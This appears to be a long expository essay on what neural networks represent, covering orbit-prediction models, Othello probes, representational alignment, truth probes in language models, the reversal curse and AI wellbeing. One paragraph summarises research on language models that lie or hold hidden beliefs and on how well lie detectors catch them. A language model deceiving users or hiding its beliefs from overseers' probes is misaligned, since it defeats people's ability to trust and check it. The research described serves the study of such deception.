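Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that depends on mass and distance. For a single planet, both methods give nearly the same predictions, but only Newton's ontology includes gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has an ontology similar to Newton's.

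"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 when predictions match exactly). The researchers then trained it on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and had it predict the rest. A model that already used forces should have done this well, but the transformer's predictions were poor. The researchers trained it further on forces in many solar systems, then looked for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five sets of solar systems. They found five different formulas, one of which, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. When they tested a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the formula was Newton's law every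 time.

Vafa and colleagues chose this test of transfer partly because a network can contain information that doesn't affect how it handles a new task. The result shows that the model did not readily use force, but it doesn't show what the model used instead.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suggest an answer in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They first found that the earlier model struggled partly because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code. The network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain numbers, added some noise during training, and simplified the problem to one planet and a fixed sun. They then varied how many positions each network could use.

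Newton's method needs only two. If r₀ is the planet's position now, r₋₁ its position one time step ago and Δt the length of the step, then its next position is approximately

r₁ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋₁ + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at r₀. Two points are not enough to draw an ellipse with any accuracy, but a hundred are plenty.

To find out what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues used *probes*, which are simple formulas or classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal states. In the network that received two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In the network that received 100 positions, the results were reversed. This second network also made better predictions, so better predictions don't indicate that a network is closer to Newton's theory.

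The difference between 0.999 and 0.9 is smaller than the contrast between Kepler and Newton suggests, since a probe can partly read both quantities in both networks. The force on the planet in this simulation depends only on the planet's position, so if a network stores position in a convenient form, a probe may be able to read the force even if the network never uses it. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the force by changing its internal representation of the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

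### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal moves using only lists of earlier moves. They wanted to know whether its internal states nevertheless recorded which squares were empty and which held black or white discs.

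A *linear* probe, which only multiplies the numbers in the units by fixed amounts and adds them up, gave poor results. A more complicated probe read the board accurately, so it looked as if the network stored the board in a complicated way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes how the researchers trained one of these probes for each of the 64 squares.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg gave a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and linear probes can read this. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 90.8% accurate in the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the last. This division suits the task because the rules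 for a legal move are the same for both players.

A little algebra shows how the wrong categories can make a probe fail. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc belongs to the player whose turn it is when s and t are equal, so we can record ownership as m = s × t, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the network stores m and t but not s. A linear probe for colour would have to find numbers a, b and c such that am + bt + c is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one:

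- Black disc, black's turn (m = 1, t = 1): a + b + c > 0
- Black disc, white's turn (m = −1, t = −1): −a − b + c > 0
- White disc, white's turn (m = 1, t = −1): a − b + c < 0
- White disc, black's turn (m = −1, t = 1): −a + b + c < 0

Adding the first two lines gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no such numbers exist. A probe that can multiply m by t will recover the colour perfectly, but only by doing the last step itself.

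So a failed probe may mean that the information isn't there, or that the researcher looked for it using categories the network doesn't use. A successful probe can also mislead, because a sufficiently powerful one could work out the whole board from the list of moves even if the network had only copied the list. Researchers therefore tend to prefer simple probes, but this assumes that the network stores its own categories in a simple form. Nanda and his colleagues had further evidence that the network uses "mine" and "yours". When they changed the network's internal representation of a square from one to the other, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

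"Black" and "belonging to the player whose turn it is" can describe the same disc, just as Ralph's two descriptions both fit Ortcutt. The probes provide evidence about something like the de dicto question, because only one of the descriptions matches a division that the network makes. Probing revealed this division only after someone thought to test for it, and there may be others that nobody has tested for.

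Vafa and colleagues proposed that the categories in game-playing networks may be groups of boards that allow the same moves. They trained the networks a little more, so that they would output the entire board. The networks often got squares wrong, but frequently produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Results from the taxi model suggest that a network can represent both such groups and the individual members. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal patterns in that model, yet Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all of them apart.

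### Measuring how alike two networks are

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that large networks are becoming more alike inside, even when some learn from images and others from text. This contrasts with the studies above, which might lead us to expect every network to divide the world in its own way. The paper suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. Its evidence comes from measures of *representational alignment*, the similarity between two systems' internal states when both receive the same inputs.

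We can't compare the states of two networks unit by unit, because unit 7 in one has no particular connection with unit 7 in the other. Instead we can ask whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar. If f(xᵢ) is the list of numbers that a network produces for input xᵢ, its *kernel* is a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

The dot means that we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The alignment between two networks with kernels K and L is then

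alignment = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

where each sum covers every pair of inputs, in both orders. The standard version, *centred kernel alignment*, first subtracts each network's average state. The result is between 0 and 1.

An example uses three photographs (of a cat, a dog and an oak) and three tiny networks. Networks A and C have one unit each, and B has two.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
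|---|---|---|---|
| State for the cat | −2 | (2, −2) | −2 |
| State for the dog | −1 | (1, −1) | 3 |
| State for the oak | 3 | (−3, 3) | −1 |
| Similarity of cat and dog | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Similarity of cat and oak | −6 | −12 | 2 |
| Similarity of dog and oak | −3 | −6 | −3 |

The states in each network already average zero. Every similarity in B is twice the corresponding one in A, including each photograph's similarity to itself, so the alignment between A and B is exactly 1, even though their units hold different numbers. The cat resembles different things in A and C, and the alignment between these two networks is 4/196, or about 0.02.

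A second measure uses only *nearest neighbours*. For each input, we list the inputs closest to it in each network and calculate the proportion that the two lists share. With one neighbour per list, the lists for A and B match completely. In both networks, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat, and the oak's is the dog. The lists for A and C differ for all three inputs.

#### Correcting for size

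Gröger, Wen and Brbić point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that unrelated networks can have high alignment scores. For example, suppose we assign A's three states to the photographs in a random order and compare the result with the original. The six possible orders have scores of 1, 0.86, 0.62, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.02, which average exactly 0.5. A score of 0.5 on only three photographs is therefore no evidence that two networks have similar internal states.

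Using more inputs reduces chance agreement between networks' internal states, but having more units per layer increases it. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance, compared with 100 for two 10-layer networks. Larger networks usually have more units and more layers, so their scores would tend to rise with size even if the networks had nothing in common.

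To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network many times, calculate the highest score after each shuffle, and find a threshold that about 95% of these scores don't exceed. They then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect alignment remains 1. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. By chance, two networks of any size would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each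 other, but not on an overall geometry. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

The correction probably weakens the original argument less than the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 suggests. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend" with centred kernel alignment. (A score that rises only slightly with ability can still follow it closely.) Their better evidence came from the neighbour measure, and that evidence survived the correction.

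*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the conclusion that only local similarity converges. The neighbour measure ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on them, so the paper introduces a global measure that ignores them too. This measure joins all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links two networks share. In network A, these links connect the cat to the dog and the dog to the oak. A network with the states 0, 3 and 7 would have the same links, although its cat and dog are relatively much further apart.

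On this measure, larger models again tended to agree more after the correction, and all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, the scores fell and the trend with size weakened, both for neighbours and for the global links. Their results suggest that networks increasingly agree on which things go together, near or far, but agree much less on how close those things are to each other.

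*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer models continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. Size may not be the main cause of the agreement between vision and language models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154 for alignment with vision models, while a text model more than 600 times smaller, trained on the text that accompanies images on the web, scored 0.184. People write such text while looking at the images or thinking of them, so some of the agreement may come from how humans categorize things.

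### Matching similarities, different contents

Even perfect alignment would not show what the networks' states are about. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment scores compare patterns of similarity, and that these patterns can't determine what a state is about, just as its reliable causes can't (Fodor's disjunction problem). In their view, Huh and colleagues may have shown only that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

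Suppose that in the three photographs, the cat is on a sofa, the dog is on a patio with a little grass behind it, and the oak is in a meadow. The number in network A might track the size of the thing photographed. Another network, G, might have a unit that tracks the amount of green in the photograph, and it could produce the same three numbers, −2, −1 and 3. The alignment between A and G would then be 1, and the photographs would have the same neighbours and distances in both networks, but A's states would be about size and G's about colour.

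A photograph of a cat on a lawn would distinguish A from G, because A would represent it as similar to the cat on the sofa, while G would represent it as more similar to the oak. With 1,024 varied photographs, very few simple properties would match by accident. But adding photographs can't distinguish between things that always appear together, so a network with states about rabbits and one with states about Quine's undetached rabbit parts could have identical kernels.

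Landau and Keren take the correction for size as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. This seems to conflate two problems. The correction removes agreement that arises by chance, but A and G agree because large things are often outdoors. We could eliminate chance agreement entirely and still not know which of the two properties a state represents.

### Changing the states

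Landau and Keren recommend finding out what later parts of a network do with a state, as Millikan's and Shea's theories of content would suggest. Suppose A and G both write captions. An experimenter could show each network the cat on the sofa and change the relevant number from −2 to 3. If A then writes "an enormous cat" and G writes "a cat in the grass", she has good evidence that the networks' states differ in content, which she couldn't tell from the original three photographs.

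Besides averaging the taxi model's states, Beckmann and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current intersection from them. The probes were right about 98% of the time. But when the researchers used what they had found with the probes to move the taxi, it took the correct turn in at most 59% of cases, compared with 93% for the averaged patterns. A probe can therefore read information very accurately without isolating the part of the state that the network uses. The researchers could also read each intersection's latitude and longitude from its pattern with great accuracy, but they did not show that the model uses these coordinates to navigate.

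Interventions have weaknesses too. An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Results can also depend on the size of the edit. The same change of intersection succeeded from 49% to 93% of the time, depending on how strongly the researchers removed one pattern and added the other. Controls such as the patterns for random intersections help by showing that not every disturbance has the same effect.

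No intervention on the taxi model could show whether its states are about New York. Suppose a city in a video game had exactly the same street plan as Manhattan. Routes through that city could have provided the same training data and produced the same internal patterns, and every edit to those patterns would have had the same result. If the model's states are about intersections in New York, that is because somebody made its training routes from a map of New York.

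## Whether language models represent statements as true or false

A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Given "The city of Paris is in", a good one assigns a high probability to "France". The resulting sentence is true, but the model might produce it without any internal state that marks it as true. Perhaps the words often occur together, or people often write that sentence. People also often repeat sentences that aren't true, such as "Humans have five senses", which leaves out balance.

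Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no notion of truth because it only predicts sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, replied that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. Natural selection favours leaving offspring, yet it has produced animals that get many things right, because this helped them survive. Keeping track of which statements are true might likewise help a model predict text, though whether any model does so has to be tested by experiment.

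### Training and testing a truth probe

Researchers look for such a state with a *truth probe*. They collect statements whose truth nobody disputes and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the model and record its internal state at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, because information in these models passes only from earlier words to later ones. They then adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels, and test it on new statements. A linear probe computes

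p = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the list of numbers recorded for a statement, μ is the average of those lists over the training statements, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers call w the *truth direction*, and states further along it get a higher p.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects, then tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30B, and the probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. When the statements contained "not", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original facts and on negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts was only 53% to 60%.

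Four sentences show how this can happen:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |

If the training statements all resemble the first two, the probe may learn to detect whether the city and country belong together. It will then be wrong about every negated sentence.

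Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to find truth without using labels. Their probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if one statement is true and the other false. The second term penalizes hedging. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.0001 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Burns and colleagues often got accuracy above 80%, slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers.

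But a probe can also achieve zero loss by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, regardless of whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result with LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, and the probe was right 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the states to remove this grammatical difference, but the same rescaling did not remove it here. Even if it had, the probe might still track something other than truth, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

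Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) included negated statements in the training data for their probes. They defined the truth direction as the difference between a model's average state for true statements and its average state for false ones. They could make a model treat false statements as true by changing its states along this direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines whether wording alone could explain how well their probes transferred to new subjects. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities and their negations was right 50% of the time on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 96% of the time for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 99% of the time for the one with 70 billion.

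Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" was much worse. The probes were right 7% of the time with the smaller model and 55% with the larger one, while the classifier was never right. With the smaller model, the probe had probably learned which pairs of numbers were labeled "true", and those labels flip when "larger" becomes "smaller".

### Negation, context and statements with no answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the trouble with negation to the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on statements without "not" and tested them on the negated versions in six subjects. The probes failed in all six with Llama-2-7B, succeeded in four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only meant doing better than chance. The probes did little better than chance on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B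 with random weights, so they did not create the distinction between true and false themselves.

The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 gave nearly every false statement a higher score than nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers ranked both affirmative and negated sentences correctly. The early layers seem to register that Paris goes with France, and later layers seem to register whether the whole sentence is true. If so, the later state reflects more than the familiarity of the words, although it could still reflect what people commonly accept. Levinstein and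 Herrmann probed late layers, so their choice of layer probably doesn't explain their result. The age of their model may matter more.

Truth directions were less reliable for statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" or a claim about how many cities on a list are in Germany. The errors may come from the model rather than the probe. If a model can't work out the sum, it doesn't represent the equation as true or false, but the researchers still count the probe as wrong when its output doesn't match the correct answer.

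Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction changed when they told the model to judge whether a statement was correct. They describe work by Schouten and colleagues (2025) in which placing a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output. Some sensitivity of this kind is appropriate, since someone who has just read that the Louvre has moved to Lyon should change her mind about where it is. But a reader of a novel keeps track of what is true in the story without believing it, and a model's state might similarly represent what is true according to its input text.

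Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that a model could hardly represent as true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" (both names are invented). Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has a third class, *neither*, and uses the model's states at every word. In 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it transferred better than the older probes between statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. However, it may classify a statement as *neither* because the names look strange, rather than because the model doesn't represent the statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that more natural examples would be a better test.

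They also tested whether the models use the "true" direction. They cut off each statement before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the model's state along the direction or against it. Then they compared how much this changed the probability of the right ending and of a random ending of the same length. The difference was 0.44 residual standard deviations for their own probe's direction and 0.16 for the direction from the kind of probe that Marks and Tegmark used. A third probe, which transferred poorly, had almost as large an effect (0.41), so changing the output is not enough to show that a direction marks truth in general. The measure also doesn't show whether the right ending became more or less likely. "Latvia" is both the true ending and the one people usually write, so the experiment can't separate truth from likelihood.

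### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each of them to some degree:

- *Accuracy:* on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the statements it marks as true are mostly true.
- *Coherence:* a statement and its negation get opposite marks, rephrasing makes no difference, and the marks extend to combinations such as "A and B".
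- *Uniformity:* one way of reading the marks works across different subjects.
- *Use:* the model uses the marks, in the way a believer uses beliefs, to determine what it writes.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a model represents statements as true or false because, as with the taxi model, a probe can accurately read information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man who forecasts share prices very well by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The uncle buys shares based on his original predictions, so the man's forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs.

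By these standards, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe does fairly well on accuracy. The evidence for coherence is weaker, since their statements include simple negations but no compound sentences. The probe is somewhat uniform across three subjects, though every statement relates just two things, such as a city and a country.

It does least well on use. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to say whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Suppose researchers change its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it then recommends the newspaper. Changing the state for one statement would have affected a decision about something else, which is close to the role in inference that Brandom requires. Changing a state so that the model completes a sentence about Riga differently doesn't show this.

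Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself. A model might represent truth differently for statements about cities than for statements about numbers, and still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the requirement is pragmatic, in that it makes a model's beliefs easier to find.

They also accept that tests of accuracy start from beliefs we share with the model, much as Davidson's principle of charity recommends. *Did you lie?* (Cooney 2026) looks for beliefs that differ from what a model writes, using 13 models with hidden beliefs. The evidence for these beliefs came from the reasoning the models write out before answering. Among 31 models that lied on instruction, probes had worked better on the more capable ones, but they did much worse on the 13 with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the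 average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney's checks favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### One person under two names

Another test is to substitute one name for another. Suppose a model can already state that George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. Researchers could train it on an invented fact, that George Eliot kept a tame jackdaw, and then ask what bird Mary Ann Evans kept. If it answers "a jackdaw", it can apply what it learned under one name to a question that uses the other.

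A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may represent the fact under a guise, as Ralph does when he suspects the man in the brown hat. Or it may have acquired only a tendency to write "jackdaw" after "George Eliot kept a tame", without representing the fact. More questions about *George Eliot* would help distinguish these cases. Unlike a model with only the tendency, a model that represents the fact under that name should be able to answer, without further training, whether her pet could fly and whether she owned a bird.

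The model may also have stored both the fact and the identity without combining them. Unlike Ralph, who has not been told that the two men are the same, the model has just output the statement that Mary Ann Evans and George Eliot are the same person. Researchers could include the identity in the question by asking about "Mary Ann Evans, who wrote as George Eliot". But the question would then contain the trained name, and a tendency to give the answer after that name might be enough to produce it.

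In the best-known related failure, a model learns a fact in one order but cannot recall it in the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. With real celebrities, GPT-4 could name the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This matters for names because identity holds in both directions. If a model can get from "George Eliot" to "Mary Ann Evans" but not back, it may be unable to recall a fact it learned under one name when asked about the other.

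The same models could reverse a statement that was in the question, so they could draw the inference. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models still handled reversals better when the information was in the prompt than when they had learned it through further training. The gap narrowed when the researchers took inferences a model had drawn from a prompt and added them to its training data. In the same year LLaDA, a language model trained to fill in missing words in any order, outperformed GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a poem. The reversal curse therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained. It is also weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, since many people who know a song can't say which line comes before another without singing it from the start.

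### From belief and desire to wellbeing

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) focuses less on language models alone than on *language agents*, which combine a model with files that record observations, goals and plans in English. Its main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues (2023) placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A program passed this goal and relevant memories to the language model, which wrote plans for the agent to follow. The agent went round the town inviting people and asking what activities they would like.

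Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent would have beliefs and desires according to most theories of them. It is disposed to act in ways that would make the party a success if its file is correct, and we can predict its actions by assuming that it wants a successful party. Fodor required states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the file seem to meet these requirements, so the agent has a language of thought, which is English. But under Schwitzgebel's theory the agent would be a borderline believer if it has no feelings, and theories that define belief by the workings of human psychology might exclude it.

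Such a file seems to supply the de dicto report that was hard to give for Fido. It might contain both "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "The man seen at the beach is not a spy". But a notebook can also contain true or false sentences without believing anything, so the argument depends on how the agent uses the sentences. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look outside the system for what gives the sentences their meaning. In their example, a program produces the number 550, which may be about a customer's credit because the designers trained the program on credit scores from human assessors.

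The argument bears on *wellbeing*, or how well a life goes for whoever lives it. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, so a successful party would benefit the agent. Other theories list goods such as knowledge and achievement, which an agent with beliefs and goals might also have. Even the theory that only pleasure matters may not exclude language agents, because some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the probability that some AI systems have wellbeing is high enough to call for extreme caution in how we treat them, though they don't claim to have proved that any do.

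Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider it an open question whether language agents are conscious, but they deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for a system that feels nothing. In response, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves like a human but has no experiences, then give it one unchanging experience of a white visual field. It seems absurd that this experience could turn the being's satisfied desires into benefits. The example shows that some kinds of experience would make no difference, but a critic can still hold that others would, such as being glad that a party went well.

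Another objection is that satisfied desires matter, but the agent doesn't have the right kind of desire. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only attraction counts towards wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses it by reasoning from its basic goals. That would exclude compulsions, but someone who doubts that the agent cares about the party will probably also doubt that reasoning about how to hold it amounts to caring.

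The argument may also apply too widely, because a novelist's characters and a company such as Microsoft can seem to have beliefs and desires too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a system has no beliefs or desires if explaining each thing it does requires citing another being's thoughts about that behaviour. This rules out a marionette and a character whose every action the novelist works out. But if the language model has beliefs about what an agent in Smallville would do next, the agent might be only the model's character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex. The comparison is imperfect, because a cortex normally belongs to one person, while the same model wrote the plans for every agent in Smallville.
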